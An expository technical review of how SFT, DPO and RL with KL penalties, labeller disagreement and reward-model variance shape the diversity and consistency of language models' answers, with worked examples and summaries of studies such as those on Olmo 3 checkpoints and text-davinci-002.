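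The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying both by ten leaves the optimum unchanged. For verifiable rewards of 0 or 1, β = 0.001 is a very weak pull. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, the average reward ranged from about 11 to 16, and on that scale a β of 0.1 could be weak too. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a published β alone how far training has narrowed the answers.

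Raising β can restore variety, but *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strong penalty also keeps the model close to its starting version, which follows human preferences less well. The penalty helps preserve bad answers as well as good but unpopular ones.

Dierking and colleagues propose an additional penalty for answers whose mix of viewpoints departs from the developer's chosen mix. In their theory, the developer could set this mix for each question. A 50/50 target on the seat question would, by design, make the model contradict itself in half of all repeated runs. Their practical method instead pools the answers to many questions. A model can meet a pooled target while always giving the same verdict on any one question, as long as its verdicts are balanced across questions.

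### When several answers earn the same reward

If two answers have equal rewards, exp(r/β) is the same for both and cancels out. Ideal training then leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of β. If labellers split evenly on the seat question, a model that began at 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no" ends with the same probabilities.

RL with verifiable rewards often produces such ties, because every correct answer typically scores 1 and every wrong one 0. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong one with 0.1. With a weak pull, the wrong answer nearly disappears and the correct ones end at about 0.67 and 0.33. GX-Chen and colleagues also count it as collapse when a good answer stays rare because it was rare at the start, but in that case training has preserved an imbalance that came from an earlier stage.

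Their own experiment with ties produced results that the formula doesn't allow. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. Most of these settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, so presumably the others settled on 2. The formula can't explain runs that ended on 2, because it implies that the less likely number can never overtake the other when rewards are equal. When the researchers adjusted the rewards so that both numbers had the same probability at the optimum, many runs learned to produce them about equally often.

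Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that concerns the path of training instead of its end point. Their equation for how the relative probability of answers i and j changes during training is

d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

Here a is an answer's advantage, its reward minus the model's current average reward. The factor p appears because the model learns from answers it has sampled, and it samples likely answers more often. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong one has 0.2. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying by p gives pushes of 0.10 and 0.06, so the gap between the two correct answers grows even though they earn the same reward.

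In a demonstration on a grid, two end points had the same reward, but 35 paths led to the first and 7 to the second. If all paths were equally likely, the first end point would get 83% of the visits. After training with GRPO, a common RL algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, the first end point got nearly 100%. A verdict that a model can reach by many lines of reasoning might gain a similar advantage.

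Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective and that a KL penalty can only soften it. This goes further than their proof, which does not include a KL penalty. With one, the penalty on an answer grows as its probability rises above its starting value, and the drift stops at the optimum given earlier. In the 70/30 example at β = 1, the model at that optimum still says "no" in 30% of runs. The equation also gives no drift if every possible answer earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero.

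The drift could plausibly explain the runs that ended on 2. The penalties in that experiment were weak, so a lucky streak of 2s early in training could have grown before the pull towards the starting model had much effect. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) give another possible reason in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. Training with a KL penalty amounts to fitting the model to the optimal distribution, using a measure that counts giving answers the optimum makes unlikely as a much larger error than missing some of the likely ones. A model that can't fit the whole optimum may therefore settle on one part of it. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from very simple models, and that a flexible one can fit an optimum with several likely answers. Their reply is convincing where the optimum is itself narrow, as with the 70/30 split at β = 0.1, but less so for the runs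 that ended on 2.

### What happens if labellers like familiar text

So far the reward has reflected only which verdict labellers prefer. They may also like familiar wording for its own sake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it with psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to believe text that is easy to read. They measure an answer's familiarity by the log-probability that a base model gives it, and split the reward into two parts:

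r = r_true + α ln(starting probability)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. If one puts this reward into the formula for the optimum, the familiarity term becomes an extra power of the starting probability:

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^γ × exp(r_true / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor cancels, leaving only the power γ. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ is 3. A split of 0.6 to 0.4 becomes 0.216 to 0.064, or about 0.77 to 0.23 when rescaled to sum to one. Two runs then disagree 35% of the time, down from 48%. So even if labellers consider two verdicts equally good, a preference for familiar text can lead the model to give its more common verdict even more often.

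To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair were to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

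This is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but weaker evidence that they favour it regardless of quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may be both more predictable and more helpful. The fitted α of 0.57 also can't be used in the formula for γ, because the researchers fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. In a 200-token answer, a difference of 0.01 per token adds up to 2.

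Training can also spread probability more evenly across answers. Some developers add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus of strength η raises the starting probabilities to the power β/(β + η), which is below 1 and so makes them more even. With typicality bias as well, the power is (β + α)/(β + η), so the two effects cancel if α and η are equal.

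### Why training can look like a lower temperature

For a single choice, a temperature of T also raises probabilities to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 1/3, the power is 3, and a split of 0.6 to 0.4 becomes 0.77 to 0.23, the same change that typicality bias produced.

A tester therefore can't tell from answers collected at one temperature setting whether training or decoding narrowed them. If the tester can control the temperature, raising it from 1 to 3 returns the trained model's probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. But the tester can attribute the sharpening to training only by knowing the probabilities before training.

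A tester with access to both the starting model and the trained one can look for changes that no temperature could produce. Temperature never alters the order of the answers, so if the starting model favours "yes" and the trained one favours "no", a reward gap or some other change in training must have caused the switch. A finer test is possible with three or more answers, because a change of temperature multiplies the log-odds between every pair of answers by the same number, while differences in reward generally don't.

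The match does not hold for longer texts, because decoding software applies the temperature to one token at a time. Suppose a reply starts with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and then gives one of four equally likely reasons. Otherwise, it starts with "No" and always continues with the same sentence. Each "Yes" reply then has probability 0.15, and the single "No" reply has probability 0.4.

Suppose a model has four possible "yes" replies, each with probability 0.15, and one "no" reply with probability 0.4. At a temperature of 1/3, the first token is "Yes" 77% of the time, regardless of how the reply continues. Cubing the probabilities of whole replies instead makes "no" win 83% of the time, because the "yes" replies total 4 × 0.15³ = 0.0135 and the "no" reply gets 0.4³ = 0.064. *Scalable power sampling*, a set of research notes, gives the factor that token-by-token temperature leaves out. For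 each possible next token, this factor is the sum of the probabilities of all its continuations, each raised to the same power. It is 1/16 for "Yes" and 1 for "No".

Zhang and colleagues define typicality bias as acting on whole replies, so it should favour a verdict with stock phrasing over one that people can phrase in many ways. The grid experiment showed the opposite effect, where the end point with more paths won. We can't determine from the formulas which effect is stronger in a real model, so that has to be measured.

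### Where real training departs from the ideal

The formula treats every question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one question can change its answers to others. Dierking and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always towards the same side of a cultural divide such as individualism versus collectivism. They left out all questions about work and family, yet the models moved towards the trained side just as strongly on those topics. Comparisons about queueing or noisy neighbours could likewise shift a model's answer about plane seats, even if no labeller saw that question.

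The same experiments support the predicted role of β. With the number of training steps fixed, a weaker pull towards the starting model made both RLHF and DPO models worse at taking the opposite side when a prompt told them to. But the comparisons in these runs nearly always favoured one side unanimously, so the result doesn't test what happens to a 70/30 split.

Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, which can leave more variety than the formula predicts, so how much real models lose at each stage has to be measured. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, against a reward model on ordinary user requests. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after a similar algorithm. With standard errors of about 0.25, these differences show no clear loss, though a measure of variety in meaning fell from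 0.22 to 0.19.

The calculation also assumes that the reward model has learned the right gap, and a weak pull magnifies any mistake. Suppose labellers split exactly evenly on the seat question, but the reward model scores "yes" 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1 the trained model answers "yes" 73% of the time, and at β = 0.01 the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Another reward model, trained on the same comparisons with a different training seed, might score "no" 0.1 higher. At β = 0.01, one of the resulting chat models would almost always answer "yes" and the other would almost always answer "no".

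## Studies of labellers and of reward models

In ideal training, a model's answer probabilities depend on how labellers split between two answers and on the score gap the reward model learns from that split. Real labellers sometimes rate the same answer differently on different days, and reward models trained on the same comparisons can score different answers highest. It is less clear whether either explains why one model gives a user two different answers, and few studies were designed to test this.

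### Why labellers disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two collections of human judgements on pairs of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as contested if labellers preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that standard, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

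The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Length was the most common cause, contributing to disagreement in 38% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the labellers had to choose between replies of 356 and 53 words. Errors and garbled text played a part in only 14% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects differences in taste or in how people read the request, and that it is wrong to treat it as simple noise.

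If so, labellers who prefer different replies may still agree on the verdict. For example, two labellers may both think it is fine to recline a plane seat but rank the replies differently because one likes short answers. But the researchers inferred the causes from the text, and a sensible reason for a disagreement doesn't prove that the labeller acted on it or would make the same choice again.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, took 720 prompts with two answers each from an Anthropic dataset and had 33 graduate students judge the answers in two formats. In one, the students rated each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, the same students picked the better of the same two answers or said that they had no preference. Two students judged each item.

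Two students who compared the same pair of answers gave the same verdict 59% of the time. A student's choice in the comparison format matched that student's own ratings only 60% of the time, though many of the mismatches involved a tie in one format. Outright reversals were rarer. Students reversed their own preference between formats 12% of the time, and two students comparing the same pair preferred opposite answers 19% of the time.

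If some items were hard to judge, students should have disagreed about the same items in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev listed the items with the largest disagreements in each format and measured the lists' overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.25, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.15 for unrelated lists. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the format and the labellers than on the items. But no student did the same format twice, so the experiment can't distinguish an effect of the format from students judging the same item differently on different occasions.

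Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models label the items, and the models' labels tended to agree with each other more than the students' did. Developers who replace human labellers with models may therefore get more consistent data, but the consistency could come from a bias the models share.

### Whether the same person gives the same rating twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't express a stable preference. They cite survey research that found people often answer questions on which they have no opinion (a "non-attitude") or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind (a "constructed preference").

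The evidence comes from two collections in which the same person rated similar items more than once on a scale of up to 100 points. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, one person saw the greeting "Hello" with the same friendly reply three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs of nearly identical items.

The other collection, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. In the 281 cases where two requests meant the same thing, their ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. Across all 673 cases of similar requests, the ratings differed by at least 15 points 36% of the time, but this figure overstates the inconsistency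 because in 392 of the 673 cases one request really was more harmful than the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 large inconsistencies in PRISM by cause and attributed 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to constructed preferences. These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgement, because they distinguished the two causes mainly by whether the content offered any basis for a preference. A changed rating of a greeting, for example, almost automatically counted as a non-attitude.

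They also report that removing the least consistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. This figure comes only from PluriHarms, where people rated requests rather than a model's answers. The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings and leave open whether filtering would improve one.

The flips occur because the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift that filtering causes, but dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much if both halves supplied equally many ratings. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

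A developer who filtered the raters in this way would probably get a stricter model than the unfiltered ratings would have produced. The flips alone are no reason to expect either model to give inconsistent answers.

### What reward models do with disagreement

Before training a reward model, developers often replace the individual labels with a majority vote. If three of four labellers prefer one answer, the training data list that answer as the winner and omit the dissenting label.

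In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models score contested pairs. They trained one model on the combined labels for each pair to predict ratings from 1 to 5. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 1.57 points when labellers agreed on the better answer, 1.22 for contested pairs, and 1.34 for pairs on which labellers had strong but opposite preferences. Training on every individual label made the reward models less decisive in general, but they still scored contested pairs much like those labellers agreed on.

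Much of the disagreement among labellers never reaches the language model. If the reward model scores one verdict above the others by almost as wide a margin on a contested question as on a settled one, training will push the language model towards a single answer in both cases. This would make its answers more consistent, contrary to the common idea that a model contradicts itself because its labellers disagreed.

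Careless or random labels could make a single model less consistent because they shrink the score gap. Suppose 90% of labellers prefer "yes" on the seat question, but a fifth of all labels are coin flips. The labels then split 82 to 18, and the best-fitting gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.5. If both answers start out equally likely, two runs of the ideally trained model disagree 30% of the time at β = 1, up from 18% without the coin flips. At β = 0.1, they still disagree less than once in a million times. Random labels therefore make repeated answers less consistent mainly when the KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

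### Varying the mix of opinions in the training data

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran a controlled test of how divided opinions affect a model. They took multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys and compared two groups at a time, such as Democrats and Republicans. They kept only questions on which the groups' most common answers differed. They varied the share of training examples that gave one group's answer from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. The remaining examples gave the other group's answer.

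The researchers trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion weights along five paths. All began with SFT, and four continued with DPO, with RL (the GRPO algorithm), or with both in either order. In SFT, the share determined how often the example answer came from the first group, and in DPO how often the preferred answer did. In RL, the researchers picked one group's answer at random as the target each time a prompt came up, and a fixed rule rewarded replies that matched it. Usually only the last stage had an uneven mix.

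The agreement score measures which group the trained model sides with. If its answer matches the first group's majority on n₁ questions and the second group's on n₂, then

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

The amplification score is the distance by which agreement overshoots the share p of the first group's answers in the training data:

amplification = agreement − p if p is above 0.5, and p − agreement if p is below 0.5

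If 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer and the model gives it on 90% of the questions, agreement is 0.9 and amplification is 0.2, or 20 points. The table averages amplification over the models, the pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixes from 10% to 90%. A model that always gave the majority's answer would average 25 points.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
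|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then RL | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, RL, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

The models were trained on 25 rewordings of each covered question, and on these questions they exaggerated the majority in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path. On other questions, their answers also moved towards the majority in the training data, but by less than the mix would suggest.

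Part of this exaggeration may come from the agreement score, which counts only the model's most probable answer, as greedy decoding would. After ideal SFT on a 70/30 mix, a model's sampled answers reproduce the mix, but its most probable answer is always the majority's, so its agreement score is 1.

Liu and colleagues checked for this with a second score that uses all the answer probabilities. Amplification shrank, most of all under SFT, but stayed positive. That check has a weakness too, because it compares the model with each group's survey answers, which often differed only slightly between groups. If one group splits 55/45 and the other 45/55, a model that gives the first answer with probability 0.7 gets the highest possible score for leaning toward the first group. A model that accurately reproduced a 70/30 mix could therefore still appear to exaggerate it.

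### How confident the models became when opinion was evenly split

The same experiment has clearer evidence about repeated answers. Liu and colleagues measured each model's confidence as

C = 1 − H / log k

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and k the number of options. C is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one is certain. The table shows the average confidence after training on a 50/50 mix. Its last column converts that figure into the chance that two sampled answers to a question with two options would disagree, which is only a rough guide because confidence varies between questions.

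| Training path | Confidence at a 50/50 mix | Implied disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | below 0.25 | over a third |
| SFT, then RL | about 0.5 | 20% |
| SFT, then DPO | about 0.7 | 10% |
| SFT, RL, DPO | nearly 0.8 | 6% |
| SFT, DPO, RL | over 0.9 | under 3% |

Opinion in the training data was equally divided in every row, so the division alone can't explain how much the answers vary. After SFT alone, a model would often contradict itself. With DPO and RL added, it would nearly always repeat its answer, siding with one group on some questions and with the other on the rest.

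Ideal training wouldn't have this effect, since two answers with equal rewards should keep their relative probabilities. One possible reason for DPO's effect is that the training data marked only one group's answer as better for each rewording, so every pair looked unanimous. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so nothing stopped one answer's chance lead from growing. The RL results also depended on the model. After SFT and RL, confidence was about 0.26 for Qwen3-8B but close to 1 for OLMo-2-7B.

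When the models wrote out reasoning before they answered, their agreement scores followed the mix in the training data much more closely. Their confidence in their final answers was also almost complete at every mix. But the researchers generated the reasoning with greedy decoding and measured confidence only after it was complete. Sampled reasoning could still lead to different answers from run to run, even if confidence in each final answer were high.

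### How far the opinion experiment can be trusted

Liu and colleagues repeated all five paths with two more training seeds, using only the questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. The exaggeration appeared with all three seeds. The typical standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and path, or about one to eight of the 100 covered questions.

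These repeats could miss much of the variation between training runs, because the agreement score is a total across questions. At a 50/50 mix, models from two training runs could each agree with Democrats on a different half of the questions. Their agreement scores would match even if they gave opposite answers to every question.

The experiment also uses each group's most common survey answer in place of live labellers' judgements, which removes all disagreement within a group and all of the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. The RL reward came from a rule rather than a learned reward model. The results therefore concern the effect of a known mix of opinions, without labelling mistakes or reward model errors.

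The order of the training stages also matters, because a slant that a model picks up early can survive later training on balanced comparisons. Liu and colleagues first used SFT to produce eleven versions of one model, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix brought every version to about 0.5. DPO on a balanced mix left them close to where they had started, as the theory predicts when neither answer has the higher reward.

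A model can pick up opinions without training on opinion questions. In a further test, small models trained on opinionated models' answers to mathematics, general-knowledge and common-sense questions. Two small models whose teachers gave opposite opinions differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points in agreement on the covered questions, while the teachers differed by 63 points. The effect is small, but labellers' opinions could spread this way to models that train on other models' output.

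### Reward models that learn from the same comparisons

Two reward models can disagree even when they are trained on identical labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Helping or Herding?* using T5, a family of older Google models. They pretrained five copies that differed only in their training seed, then trained each copy five times as a reward model on the same human judgements. This gave 25 reward models for each task, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion weights.

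On held-out comparisons that resembled the training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy at picking the more helpful reply, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. But when the researchers sampled 16 answers to a prompt and used each reward model to select the best one, two models with different pretraining seeds selected different answers more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful replies.

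Two random picks from 16 answers would differ 94% of the time, so the reward models still had much in common. Some of their choices may have been between answers of nearly equal quality. But accuracy on held-out comparisons had not revealed the disagreement, and it persisted in larger models. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, which suggests that much of how a reward model ranks answers comes from its initial weights rather than from the labellers.

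Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward models trained on the same roughly 50,000 comparisons. The models' scores for a single answer had an average variance above 4, so they typically lay about two points from their mean. The score gap between a better and a worse answer also varied across models, so different zero points do not fully explain the disagreement.

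The ten reward models share almost all their weights, although the paper describes them as independently trained. According to its appendix, the researchers trained one complete reward model, froze its language model, and then trained ten small output layers in parallel on top of it, each with only 2,048 weights. Ten complete reward models with different pretraining seeds would probably disagree more. However, nine of the layers started from scratch and trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may come from unfinished training.

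The spread may also matter less than it appears to. If one layer scores the better answer two points higher and another scores it four points higher, both would train a model to prefer that answer. Only a change in the sign of the gap would reverse the preference, and Banerjee and colleagues report how much the gaps varied but not how often they changed sign.

### How a reward model's tastes reach the trained model

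Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how the reward models' disagreement changed during RL. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt from the model in training and had the reward models rank them. The rankings matched less as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. The language model was learning to write summaries that its own reward model scored highly but other reward models scored less highly. Two language models trained with different reward models would therefore tend to become less alike, even if the same labellers had supplied every comparison.

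Combining the scores of several reward models reduced the problem but couldn't correct errors that all of them shared. Models trained for helpfulness, for example, overused formulaic answer formats. Such shared errors can make different assistants more alike.

Later comparisons also found that the choice of reward model affects the result. In *Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu, Yi and colleagues ran RL with four public reward models of about the same size. The models' accuracy on a cleaned set of human comparisons ranged from 46%, which is worse than guessing, to 78%. The most accurate model produced the best average result on the mixed test, and the least accurate produced the worst. The reward models differed in much more than their random seeds, so this comparison is about differences in quality rather than chance variation.

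*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) compares a language model trained with a standard reward model to one trained with a reward model that scored answers more consistently. Human raters found the second model's answers more useful, but hardly more relevant or factual. The raters judged the quality of the answers, not whether repeated answers agreed, so the experiment doesn't show whether an inconsistent reward model produces a language model with inconsistent answers.

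Researchers need several training runs for each reward to attribute such differences to the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested two reward rules with three training seeds each and found more variation between runs than between rules. With one rule, the measured effect changed sign from seed to seed.

### When a single model contradicts itself

Disagreement among reward models makes the language models trained with them differ from one another. It doesn't make any single model inconsistent, because the reward model is used only during training. A user would notice the contradiction only by comparing two such models.

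Some systems do run a reward model while they answer. They sample several replies and show the user the one with the highest score, as in the test with 16 answers. This makes the answer more consistent. If the language model outputs "yes" with probability 0.6 and the reward model always scores "yes" higher, the user sees "no" only when all 16 samples are "no", which happens less than once in two million times. If the reward model always scored "no" higher, the user would see "yes" about once in 3,500 times.

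Labellers are a more plausible cause of answers that vary with a question's wording. If people rate the same request differently when it is reworded, a reward model might learn to respond to the wording, and a language model trained with it might do the same. The language model could then give opposite answers to two versions of one question, even with greedy decoding. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that reward models may learn such effects, but they did not train one to test this.

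A model can favour an option because of its position in a list without any feedback from labellers or a reward model. Liu and colleagues gave three ordinary instruction-tuned models the survey questions in five versions, one of which listed the options in reverse order. The answers to the reversed version differed from those to the other versions on 47% to 51% of questions on average, depending on the model. The corresponding base models were even more sensitive to order, choosing whichever option came first on at least 95% of the questions. These choices are not opinions, because base models have not learned to answer in this format.

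## Comparisons of one model before and after each training stage

Developers usually save a copy of a model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. Researchers with access to these checkpoints can ask them all the same questions, with the same decoding settings, and see at which stage the answers become more alike. They also need to know what each stage did, and one of the best-known early comparisons was wrong about this.

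### The wrong explanation for text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post from the AI safety company Conjecture by a researcher who writes as Janus, compares OpenAI's instruction-tuned model text-davinci-002 with an older base model, davinci. When Janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, it replied nearly the same way every time, saying that the question has no one answer. It often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. Janus also asked both models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

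Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the replies about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense without first expressing a different view. The two models also seemed to rank the numbers in unrelated orders, which changing the temperature cannot do. But some of that difference may predate the instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002 was built on a newer base model than davinci.

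Janus originally blamed RLHF in the title of *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post now has a shorter title and opens with a correction, because several sources told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. Scale, a company that supplies training data, says in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* that OpenAI had used SFT on human-written answers and highly scored model answers. Human judgement still affected the model through the choice of example answers, but no RL step trained it towards the answers a reward model scores highest.

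In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that its InstructGPT models were now the default for developers. Ouyang and colleagues had trained InstructGPT with RLHF, so readers mistakenly assumed that the models on offer had been too. Only a sidenote mentioned a "similar but slightly different" training method. Janus talked about the effects of RLHF on text-davinci-002 with dozens of people over several months, and nobody objected. In a later online discussion, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, people were still arguing about who was at fault.

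Another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, describes tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model's answers did not concentrate on 97. On four prompts that asked for random numbers, the base model's answers were not reliably more varied than those of the two tuned models. The post suggests that the KL penalty kept the RLHF model close to its starting point, while ordinary SFT has no such penalty.

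One commenter was not persuaded because they had found poems by text-davinci-003 much more alike than poems by text-davinci-002. They argued that the tests may have missed this by measuring only next-token probabilities. The commenter recalled a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Such a model can have many options for each word and still always reach the same ending.

Studies that compared whole answers also had mixed results. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following, according to a summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026).

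### Measuring how much whole answers differ

Ettinger and colleagues published the Olmo 3 models at every stage, together with the training data, so others can see how they were trained. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion weights, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Some of the models write out reasoning first, which the researchers deleted before comparing the answers.

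Their main measure depends on a separate program that turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The spread of the answers to a prompt is

D = 1 − average of cos(e_i, e_j)

where e_i and e_j are the embeddings of two answers and the average covers all pairs, of which 16 answers make 120. D is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they are unrelated.

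The researchers also report the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct answers from the same cosines. If the 16 answers formed two unrelated groups, each made up of eight identical answers, D would be 0.53 and the Vendi score would be 2. Agreement between the two measures isn't independent confirmation, because both are calculated from the same embeddings.

Neither measure counts contradictions. "Reclining your seat is rude" and "Reclining your seat isn't rude" are about the same topic and use almost the same words, so their embeddings may be close together. A fall in spread therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model contradicts itself less often.

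### Which stages narrowed the answers

Olmo 3's two main lines of instruction-tuned models are Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RL. The table shows the average spread after each stage as a share of the base model's spread.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | 38% | 62% |
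| After DPO | 34% | 39% |
| After RL | 38% | 34% |

The Think model lost 62% of the base model's spread at SFT and almost nothing afterwards. The Instruct model lost 38% at SFT and another 23% at DPO. Both ended with an average Vendi score of about 1.8, down from 3.4 for the base model.

Decoding can't explain these losses, because every checkpoint ran with the same settings. Those settings put the base model at a slight disadvantage, since its developers recommend a temperature of 1. Its spread was 11% smaller at the lower temperature than at the recommended settings, which is small compared with Think's 62% loss.

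Disagreement among labellers about particular answers can't directly explain the losses at DPO either, since the Olmo 3 preference pairs came from models.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the training data. Think's example answers came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from more sources. Two teachers that answer in similar ways give the model a narrow range of answers to imitate, and ideal SFT would reproduce that range exactly.

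The comparison is less clean than it appears in the table, because SFT for Instruct started from the Think checkpoint after SFT, not from the base model. The spread fell to 38% of the base model's after the first round of SFT, and a second round on broader data then raised it to 62%. The 38% loss is therefore the net result of both rounds.

The recovery is evidence that SFT doesn't always narrow a model's answers. It doesn't prove that the number of teachers caused the recovery, since the second round also removed the written reasoning and added new kinds of task. To isolate the effect of the data, someone would have to train the same base model on several mixtures of examples and keep everything else the same. Karouzos and colleagues leave that experiment for later work.

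Instruct may have lost more spread at DPO partly because it had more left to lose. But that isn't the whole explanation, because DPO removed 37% of Instruct's remaining spread and only about 11% of Think's. These figures are averages, and the losses varied widely between tasks. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, Instruct lost 8% of the base model's spread at SFT and 48% at DPO. On story writing, it lost 49% at SFT and 9% at DPO. The larger loss came at SFT on nine of the 15 tasks.

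RL had small and inconsistent effects on average, but its effect on a single task could be large. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's spread by 21% of the base model's value, and RL then cut it by 37%.

### Why RL alone left most of the variety

The Olmo 3 developers also trained six models with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. These models kept 93% of the base model's spread on average, so RL with verifiable rewards evidently doesn't have to make a model's answers uniform.

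The result is less impressive because most of these models had also learned little, and a training stage that hardly changes what a model can do would likely leave its answers varied. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, and the RL models solved between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

One of the six models is an exception. It trained on code for longer than the others, and its success rate on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, rose from the base model's 1.6% to 66.5%. Even so, its answers on that test were slightly more varied overall than the base model's. This result comes from one model on one test.

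The type of reward also made some difference. The model trained on rewards for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's spread, while one trained on rewards for working code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail tests of code leave fewer acceptable answers.

### Switching off the reasoning

Think's answers might be alike because the model reasons its way to one conclusion before it replies. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues kept the weights the same but inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so the model had to answer at once. The table gives the spread D for five of the tasks.

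| Task | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Contested questions | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |

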